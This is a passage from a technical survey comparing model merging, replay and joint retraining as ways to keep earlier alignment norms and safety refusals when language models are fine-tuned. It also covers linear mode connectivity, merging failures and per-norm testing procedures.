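| Linear merge | 48.6% | 75.0% |
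| SLERP merge | 57.8% | 78.0% |
| TIES merge | 65.1% | 63.6% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 55.9% | 78.5% |

SLERP and DARE-TIES both beat the model trained on the 15% mix on both measures. But the model trained only on safety data also beat it, and reduced harm more than any merge did, so that mix was a weak example of what joint training can do. The researchers tried several merging coefficients but only one data ratio for the baseline, and a fairer test would tune both.

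The averages also hide losses in some languages. English benefited least from merging the DPO models, and the linear merge did about 25% worse on safety in English than the mixed model. A developer who checked only the average could miss a norm weakening for speakers of one language.

Aakanksha and colleagues then trained a separate model for each of six languages, with 15% safety data in each model's training mix, and merged them all. Harmful answers fell by up to 6.6% more than with joint multilingual training, and general performance improved by up to 3.8%. Merging only the English, French and Spanish models worked better than merging all six, by about 2% on safety and 6% on general performance. So adding more models to a merge can increase interference even when they all learn the same kind of behaviour.

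Both experiments trained models in parallel for objectives the developers wanted at the same time. They measured how well a model can combine safety with usefulness. Neither included an earlier training stage whose preferences a later stage could erase.

### Using a merge to predict the result of retraining

A developer can also use merging to decide which data to retrain on. With six datasets there are 63 possible combinations, and training a model on each one would take a lot of compute. In *Merge to Mix*, Tao, Vinken and colleagues (2025) instead trained one model per dataset, averaged the models for each combination, and used each average's accuracy to predict how well joint training on the same datasets would work.

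Across combinations, the correlation between the merged model's accuracy and the jointly trained model's accuracy was 0.78 for image classification and 0.57 for language tasks. In the language experiments, merged accuracy therefore accounted for only about a third of the variation in joint-training accuracy. It was still a much better predictor than measures of similarity between datasets, whose correlations were at most 0.17 in absolute value.

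On images, the best merge for each task averaged 58.7% accuracy, compared with 52.4% for models trained jointly on the same data. On several of these tasks, fine-tuning on other datasets had made the original model worse, and the merges were less affected.

On language tasks the averages were almost equal, at 0.491 and 0.489, but this comparison shows little. The two scores are identical for six of the nine skills, probably because the method selected only one dataset for each, which makes the "merged" and "jointly trained" models the same. The comparison also favours merging because it uses the combination of datasets whose merge did best on validation data. When Tao and colleagues instead picked the best combination for joint training, the jointly trained models averaged 0.512.

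These experiments measured task accuracy and used no preference pairs. A developer could still adapt the idea to choose which old preference datasets to include in a retraining run, as long as the validation data covered the earlier norms.

### Restoring refusals after later fine-tuning

Safety studies are closer to the hedging example because they start with a model that already has the norm. Instruction-tuned models usually refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning them on harmless tasks can weaken those refusals. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) tested whether averaging the fine-tuned model with the original would restore them.

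Researchers fine-tuned Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on reasoning, medical conversations, programming or tool use, then used a classifier to count harmful answers to two sets of harmful instructions. Fine-tuning increased the number of harmful answers in every setting. Merging often brought it back close to the starting model's level while maintaining or improving performance on the new task. Merging also restored most of Llama's lost ability to follow precise instructions.

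Merging had the opposite effect on safety in Hu and colleagues' experiments. They merged with a checkpoint from before post-training, whereas Farn's team averaged with one that had already learned to refuse.

The method needed no safety data, even to choose λ. Farn and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 and picked the one that did best on validation data for the new task. This protects the earlier norm only if performance on the new task peaks at a fairly low λ. If the earlier norm were hedging and the new task were brevity, answers would probably keep getting shorter as λ increased, so this procedure would give a λ of 0.9.

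However, the researchers compared merging only with two weak baselines, dropout and weight decay, which are general methods for limiting overfitting. They chose these because, like merging, they need no extra data. The experiment shows that merging is a good choice when a developer has only the two models, but it doesn't show how merging compares with replay or joint retraining.

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) provide part of the missing comparison in *SafeMERGE*. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on school mathematics or medical research questions and tried several ways to keep them safe. One baseline, SafeInstruct, mixes extra safety examples into the fine-tuning data. This resembles replay, but the examples come from a public dataset rather than the model's original safety training. Another baseline, which they attribute to Farn and colleagues, merges the whole fine-tuned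 model with an instruction-tuned one.

The table gives averages over the eight combinations of model and task, calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Accuracy on the new task | Harmful answers (DirectHarm test) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.7% | 12.2% |
| Fine-tuned model | 70.3% | 23.2% |
| Extra safety data (SafeInstruct) | 70.3% | 12.0% |
| Whole-model merge | 67.0% | 14.1% |
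| Selective merge (SafeMERGE) | 71.0% | 8.9% |

Adding safety data gave higher accuracy than the whole-model merge in all eight cases and fewer harmful answers in seven. Even substitute data worked better than plain merging in this test, which matters for developers who have lost the original preference pairs but could write or find similar ones.

SafeMERGE did best by merging only some layers. For each layer, it subtracts the pretrained model's weights from the instruction-tuned model's, which roughly shows how safety training changed that layer. It then uses cosine similarity to measure how closely the new LoRA update follows the directions of that change. If the similarity is below a threshold, usually between 0.65 and 0.75, it averages the update with one from a separate safety-trained model. On Llama-3.1, choosing layers by how far their weights had moved cut mathematics accuracy to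 42.1%, compared with 78.5% for the cosine rule, and left twice as many harmful answers.

SafeMERGE also depends on safety data, since its second model is trained on up to 2,500 examples from the same public dataset that SafeInstruct uses. On average, its merged models gave fewer harmful answers than the original models, so they had learned additional caution as well as retaining what the originals had. The harmfulness tests do not lower a model's score for refusing harmless questions, and the results of Yang and colleagues show how much merging can change the rate of such refusals.

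### Why the experiments disagree

Some comparisons of merging and retraining did not give both methods the same amount of data or tuning. Wolf and colleagues trained the retrained reward model on four times as many pairs at once as any model in the average. Aakanksha and colleagues searched for good merging coefficients but compared the merged models with a model trained on one fixed data mix.

Methods with access to the same data can require very different amounts of training. If k datasets of the same size arrive one at a time and the developer retrains on everything after each, the total is 1 + 2 + … + k = k(k+1)/2 units, where one unit is training on one dataset once. For ten datasets, this is 55 units, compared with 10 for training on each dataset once and merging. Replaying a tenth of every earlier dataset takes 14.5. Joint retraining therefore requires much more training as datasets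 accumulate, but replay stays fairly close to merging, which also requires tests to choose its coefficients.

Whether merging works better than retraining also depends on how much the preferences conflict. When all the datasets express the same preferences, joint training has more examples of them, as in the simulation with the gold model. When objectives partly conflict, training a separate model for each one may prevent the strongest signal from dominating, which could explain why the best merging methods did well on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Joint training has the advantage that it can reach weights off the line between the separate models, as in the earlier quadratic example.

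Joint retraining also allows corrections that merging does not. In the earlier example of hedging and contraception, a developer who has the preference pairs can delete those that teach the rejected refusals, or reverse their labels, and then retrain. Merging in the old checkpoint would bring back both norms.

Old data is useful for merging too, because the developer has to choose λ. A small set of held-out pairs from the earlier stage is enough to check whether a norm has survived, but those pairs could also be used for replay. In the task sequences of Kleiman and colleagues, replay did slightly better than frequent merging. A developer with a useful sample of the earlier data may therefore waste it by using it only to tune the merge.

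Larger models may narrow the gap, but there is little evidence for this. Bigger reward models helped prediction ensembles in the RLHF simulation, but Farn and colleagues found no consistent relation between model size and the loss of safety among models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The language models in all these comparisons had at most nine billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the ranking would hold for the much larger models that most people use.

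### Conditions that favour each option

A developer can combine merging with retraining. LifeAlign combined replay with merging and did better than replay alone on a sequence of preference datasets. A developer can also continue training after a merge. When Aakanksha and colleagues merged supervised models and then applied DPO, harmful answers fell by 61.2%, compared with 57.8% when they applied DPO before merging. However, the win rate on general prompts was 74% instead of 78%.

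| Situation | Option it favours | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier data is gone, but the earlier checkpoint remains | Merging | Tested for refusals by Farn and colleagues, against dropout and weight decay only |
| One model must combine objectives that partly conflict | Merging, with a method that limits interference | Tested by Yang and colleagues, mainly on models trained in parallel; most merging methods did not beat the best data mix |
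| All the data exists and the preferences have not changed | Joint retraining | Tested by Wolf and colleagues on small reward models |
| People have rejected some earlier norms but not others | Joint retraining on corrected data | Inferred: one λ cannot separate the norms |
| A sample of the earlier data, or a good substitute, exists | Replay | Tested for refusals by Djuhera and colleagues, with substitute data |
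| New datasets keep arriving and full retraining costs too much | Replay, or merging if no old data remains | Inferred from the amount of training each requires |
| Both a sample of the data and the earlier checkpoint exist | Replay and merging together | Tested on average retention across preference datasets in LifeAlign, but not on the oldest norm alone |

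## Where does linear mode connectivity fail, and can a norm be lost even where it holds?

Linear mode connectivity fails most clearly between models that were pretrained separately, where the model halfway between their weights can be almost useless. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model usually have much lower barriers between them, but these grow with longer fine-tuning and can also appear when two models learn to rely on different cues. A merged model can lose an earlier norm even when there is no barrier. Researchers measure barriers as an average over many examples, and a narrow norm contributes very little to that average.

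### Separate pretraining

Developers regularly replace the pretrained model they build their policies on. A policy trained on dataset A from the old base and one trained on B from the new base then don't share a starting point. Li and Shen measured how badly such models average, using pairs of public language models with the same architecture but separate pretraining runs. In each Pythia pair, one model was trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and the other on a deduplicated version of it. Another pair, with 1.8 billion parameters per model, used less similar data, with one model trained on the Pile and the other on a collection of educational web pages.

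| Pair of models | Barrier | Barrier after matching |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| Hugging Face, 1.8 billion | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.10 | 1.53 |

The barriers are differences in average log loss per token on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss, so a model with a perplexity of 13 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. Both of the larger Pythia models had a perplexity of about 13, but their average had a perplexity of 558. For OLMo, averaging raised perplexity from about 11 to more than 30,000.

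### Matching the two models first

The last column of the table shows the barriers after matching, which rewrites the models so that their corresponding parts line up, without changing what either one computes. Reordering hidden units is often not enough for Transformers. Their attention layers, for example, multiply a query by a key to determine how much one token draws on another. Suppose one model has a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3, while the other has −2 and −3. Both products are 6, so the models behave identically, but averaging them makes both weights 0. Reordering cannot fix this because there is only one unit, so one model's signs have to be flipped before averaging.

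Real query and key weights are matrices, and multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix has no effect if a matching change to the keys cancels it. Theus and colleagues sort such symmetries into four classes, from the most restrictive to the most general: reordering units, splitting or mixing them in certain proportions, rotating the space all the layers share, and applying any invertible map. Their framework can also align Transformers of different widths, which would help a developer whose new base model is wider than the old one.

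The right transformation is hard to find. Li and Shen first tried making the two sets of weights as similar as possible, which slightly raised the barrier for the smaller Pythia pair, to 4.75. A method from Theus and colleagues reduced it to 0.42 by using gradient descent to lower the loss of the interpolated models directly. Li and Shen reached 0.23 by adjusting both models instead of one. For the largest models, this took about a day on four GPUs.

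The merged model lost some of its abilities even when the barrier was low. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the smaller Pythia model scored 83.9%. Interpolation without matching scored 35.5%. Interpolation after matching scored 64.4%, almost 20 points below the Pythia model, although the barrier was only 0.23.

The choice of text probably explains part of this gap. Li and Shen learned the transformations on Wikipedia articles and measured the barrier on other articles from Wikipedia. After matching, a merge of the larger Pythia models at λ = 0.1 had a perplexity of 9.7, compared with 13 for either original. The transformations leave the original models' outputs unchanged but alter those of the merged models, and learning them on Wikipedia seems to have tuned the merged models to it. A norm about medical advice would not benefit in this way unless the matching data included it.

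How well matching by reordering alone works also depends on the network's width. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) aligned image classifiers this way in *BUMP* and found that barriers remained large at the standard width and at twice that width. In networks 16 times as wide, moving a model 10% of the way towards its matched partner raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. Without matching, the same step lowered it by 0.07 points.

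Even the best matching methods require compatible architectures and, in Li and Shen's version, the same tokens. A developer who changes the base model can avoid this problem by scoring the new policy's answers with the old reward model, which takes text as input and so does not need weights that match the policy's. Its scores may be less reliable on the new policy's answers, but it can still reward a norm that the developer no longer has the data to teach.

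### Longer fine-tuning

Fine-tuned models start close together and move apart as training continues. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) measured how this affects merging. They fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters, using a separate model for each of five subjects: mathematics, programming, instruction following, multilingual text and safety. They trained each model for five times as many steps as it took to reach its lowest loss on held-out data, and kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up so that the models would overfit.

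The average barrier between two of these models grew steadily but stayed below 0.35, even at five times the reference duration. If the loss is the usual log loss, perplexity rose by at most 42%. By comparison, perplexity rose about 42-fold between the larger Pythia models before matching. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that LoRA keeps the models in the same region by restricting how the weights can change. They tested only LoRA with one set of training settings, so training all the weights could produce higher barriers.

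The merged models' behaviour changed much more than the barrier suggests. The table shows how often merges of all five 4-billion-parameter models refused harmful requests.

| Merging method | Reference duration | 3 times as long | 5 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 25.5% | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| Task arithmetic | 42.0% | 50.0% | 44.0% |
| TIES | 53.5% | 68.5% | 64.0% |
| DARE with TIES | 53.5% | 60.0% | 61.5% |

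With plain averaging, longer training removed three quarters of the refusals and lowered average accuracy on the other four subjects by 14 to 23 percentage points, depending on model size. TIES gave its best accuracy with models trained past the reference duration, possibly because it discards the small, inconsistent changes that overfitting adds. But TIES did not always preserve refusals. In the two-billion-parameter models, the refusal rate with TIES fell from 36.0% at the reference duration to 16.5% at three times that duration. Kozodoi and colleagues also cite earlier work on smaller models of other types, in which TIES and DARE got worse with overtraining.

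These models learned their subjects in parallel, and the plain average gave the safety model only a fifth of the weight. The experiment therefore measures how well a merge combines abilities with refusals, not how well it retains an earlier norm. Still, it shows that a developer cannot infer the refusal rate from a moderate barrier.

The size of an update does not reliably predict forgetting either. In *Geometry Conflict*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sequences of tasks and compared several ways to predict forgetting. Update size had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the loss of performance on earlier tasks. A measure of how well the updates fitted the changes already present in the model had a higher correlation, 0.59 overall and 0.86 for the largest model.

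That second measure can miss a conflict between norms. It represents each update Δ by the matrix ΔᵀΔ, which records the directions in which the update acts and how strongly. The opposite update, −Δ, gives the same matrix, so if training on B precisely reversed what the model learned from A, the measure would detect no conflict. Wang and colleagues also measured whether the tasks' gradients pointed in opposite directions, and found that this revealed different problems. Their experiments cover tasks and abilities, so neither measure has been shown to predict the loss of a preference.

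### Different optimisers

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, and different optimisers lead to different kinds of solutions. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares AdamW, the standard choice for language models, with a newer optimiser called Muon. Both are normally used with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. If the decay has strength w and training converges, AdamW reaches a solution in which no single weight exceeds 1/w in size, while Muon reaches one in which no weight matrix can stretch its input by more than a factor of 1/w.

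Zhang and colleagues constructed a case in which two optimisers fit the data perfectly with a small two-layer network, but every path between their solutions passes through higher loss. In sufficiently wide two-layer networks, all the solutions allowed by one optimiser's limit are connected to each other, but solutions from two different optimisers may or may not be connected.

They also trained GPT-2 models from scratch. Low-loss paths connected the models, including pairs trained with different optimisers, but simple linear interpolation between them crossed a substantial loss barrier. The barrier also appeared between models trained with the same optimiser, so a difference in optimiser cannot be the only cause. These models shared no earlier training, so the results do not show whether changing the optimiser between rounds of fine-tuning creates a barrier, for example when a developer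 trains a model on A with AdamW and then continues from it on B with Muon.

### Mixture-of-experts routing

Many of the largest language models use a mixture of experts. Some of their layers contain many smaller networks, the experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The router scores expert i as W_i·x + b_i, where x is the token's internal representation, and selects the highest-scoring experts.

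Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, proved that, under certain conditions, routers have only two symmetries: the model's output stays the same if the experts are renumbered or if the same amount is added to every expert's score. Differences in numbering matter when two models are averaged, but differences in the added amount don't, because the average still raises every score equally. After matching the experts of separately trained models, Tran and colleagues found linear mode connectivity in several types of mixture-of-experts model.

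Mixture-of-experts models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint already have their experts in the same order, but the router can still cause problems when they are merged, because a small change in its scores can send a token to a different expert.

| Model | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | 0 | 2 | Expert 1 |
| New | 0 | 3 | 2 | Expert 2 |
| Equal merge | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | Expert 3 |

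For every λ between one third and two thirds, the merged model selects an expert that neither original model would have used. If expert 1 had learned to hedge on medical questions, the merged model could abruptly stop hedging as λ passed one third. Selecting several experts at once would reduce this effect, and fine-tuning may change the scores much less than in this example. But a developer who merges such models should check whether medical prompts still reach the same experts.

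### Models that reach the same judgement for different reasons

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model can still have a loss barrier between them. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) examined text classifiers fine-tuned on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, whether two questions ask the same thing, and whether a sentence is grammatical. On each task, the models fell into clusters. Loss stayed low on the line between two models in the same cluster but could rise sharply between clusters. Diagnostic examples showed that the clusters corresponded to different strategies for solving the task. In the first task, a classifier could analyse the structure of the sentences or check whether they share many words.

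In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) argued that if no straight low-loss path connects two image classifiers, the classifiers rely on different features of the image. But classifiers that rely on different features can still be connected by such a path. Hess and colleagues merged classifiers that had learned different shortcuts, and accuracy on images without the shortcut did not collapse.

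Reward models could differ in the same way. In dataset A, the hedged answers are also longer, so one reward model might learn to reward admissions of uncertainty while another learns to reward length. They would rank almost every pair in A the same way, but would rank a short hedged answer and a long, confident diagnosis in opposite orders. If a barrier separated the two models, their average could do worse than either, even on the pairs they rank the same way.

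Ramé and colleagues found no barrier between the two reward models they interpolated, but they did not test which cues each model used. Researchers could test the idea directly by training several reward models from one base, sorting them by cue with pairs that separate hedging from length, and comparing the barriers within and between the groups. The result would also matter for merging across training stages, because a dataset about brevity could change the reason for a preference without changing the preference.

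Comparing models' internal representations may predict merging failures better than comparing their weights. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) found that some combinations of specialised language models performed very badly after merging, whichever merging method was used. These failures were strongly correlated with incompatible representations but hardly correlated with measures of conflict between the weights. This is a problem for methods such as TIES, which look for conflicts in the weights. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, 2026) similarly found that most methods designed to reduce interference did not notably improve on the base model when applied to a varied set of fine-tuned models.

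### Merged models that score well but write badly

Merging models can cause text degeneration, usually repetition or incoherence, in parts of an answer even when overall benchmark performance seems to improve. Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) reported this in *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, which studied merging as a way to align models with diverse human preferences. They tested interpolation between models and extrapolation beyond them, using sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and three methods: task arithmetic, TIES, and DARE combined with TIES.

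Such faults can be common in answers but rare among tokens. Suppose a merged model has a 0.1% chance at each token of falling into a loop. The chance that this happens somewhere in an answer of 500 tokens is

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

The average loss on fixed text might barely change, because in that test the model continues from correct text rather than from its own mistakes. Accuracy on preference pairs has the same limitation, since it also scores existing answers.

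Merging can also preserve one safety behaviour while destroying another. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned two copies of a small Gemma model, one to classify how harmful a request is and one to refuse adversarial requests. They then merged the two copies using each of four methods. The merged models still refused 81–85% of the adversarial requests, but classified harm with at most 12.9% accuracy.

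The refusal model had larger task vectors in every layer, so methods sensitive to size favoured it. A developer who tested only refusals would have thought the merge had succeeded. The two behaviours were trained in parallel, so neither was an earlier norm overwritten by later training, but the same imbalance could arise between an old preference and a new one.

### Why a flat average loss does not prove retention

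Suppose 2% of the test pairs concern hedging and the rest concern other preferences. If accuracy on the hedging pairs falls from 90% to 40%, overall accuracy falls by

0.02 × (90 − 40) = 1 percentage point

An improvement of just over one point on the other pairs would hide the loss completely.

The same problem affects barriers. At any λ, let b be the rise in loss above the interpolated value. The rise over the whole test set is

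b_all = 0.02 × b_hedging + 0.98 × b_other

Suppose both original models hedge reliably, with a loss of 0.13 on those pairs, and the merged model's loss is 1.63. The merged model then gives the hedged answer a 20% probability of winning, down from 88% in the originals. The rise of 1.5 adds only 0.03 to b_all. On the other pairs, the loss may well dip below the interpolated value, as it does in the quadratic example. If b_other is −0.04, b_all is about −0.01. The test would show no barrier, although the merge had reversed a preference that both originals held.

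Choosing a merge by its average score can make this worse. Kozodoi and colleagues tested greedy soup, a method that adds a model to the merge only if doing so improves a validation score, which in their case measured accuracy. They suggest that the method may have left out the safety model when including it lowered accuracy. At the reference duration, greedy soup's largest merged model refused 23.0% of harmful requests, compared with 53.5% for TIES.

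### A test for each norm

The remedy is to measure every important norm separately. For the hedging example, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the norms that the merged model must keep, and collect held-out pairs for each one. If dataset A is gone, write new pairs and check that the old model ranks them correctly.
2. Merge the models at many values of λ, for example in steps of 0.1, and add more values wherever a score changes sharply.
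3. Score each norm separately at every λ, and compare the results with a minimum chosen in advance.
4. Count the pairs that the old model ranked correctly and the merged model gets wrong.
5. Generate new answers to prompts about each norm, and read them.
6. Check the chosen merge on pairs that played no part in choosing λ.

The following invented results show how the third step changes the decision. Again, hedging makes up 2% of the pairs.

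| λ | Other pairs | Hedging pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 90% | 70.4% |
| 0.3 | 76% | 88% | 76.2% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 80% | 80.0% |
| 0.7 | 82% | 55% | 81.5% |
| 1 | 81% | 40% | 80.2% |

Overall accuracy is highest at λ = 0.7, where the model has lost most of its preference for hedging. If the developer requires at least 80% on hedging, the best choice is λ = 0.5, which lowers overall accuracy by 1.5 points but scores 25 points higher on hedging, the earlier norm.

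The test needs enough pairs for each norm. A general test set of 1,000 pairs would contain only 20 about hedging, so one pair would change the hedging score by five percentage points. With about 400 pairs per norm, a measured accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about three points.

The pairs should also separate the norm from other features that usually accompany it. If every hedged answer is longer than its alternative, a model that merely favours longer answers will pass. The developer should include some pairs that match a short hedged answer with a long, confident one. The researchers who studied text classifiers used diagnostic examples in the same way to tell strategies apart.

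Counting individual reversals reveals changes that cancel out in the accuracy score. Suppose the old model ranks 360 of 400 hedging pairs correctly and the merged model ranks 345 correctly. The merge may have reversed 20 correct judgements and corrected 5 wrong ones, or reversed 45 and corrected 30. Accuracy is the same in both cases, but the second loses more than twice as many correct judgements. If most of the reversals concern one topic, such as children's symptoms, the developer can treat that topic as a separate norm and test it with more pairs.

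A policy's generated answers are the most important evidence about it. A policy may rank a hedged answer above an unhedged one and still generate neither, because it assigns a higher probability to a third answer. It is important to sample several answers to each prompt, since a merge of opposed norms can give different answers to the same question. Long answers need particular attention because degeneration has more chances to appear in them.

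Sometimes no λ meets every minimum. The developer can then try separate coefficients for different layers or add some of the new test pairs to the training data, as long as other pairs remain for the final check. If neither works, the developer needs to retrain the model on the earlier norm.
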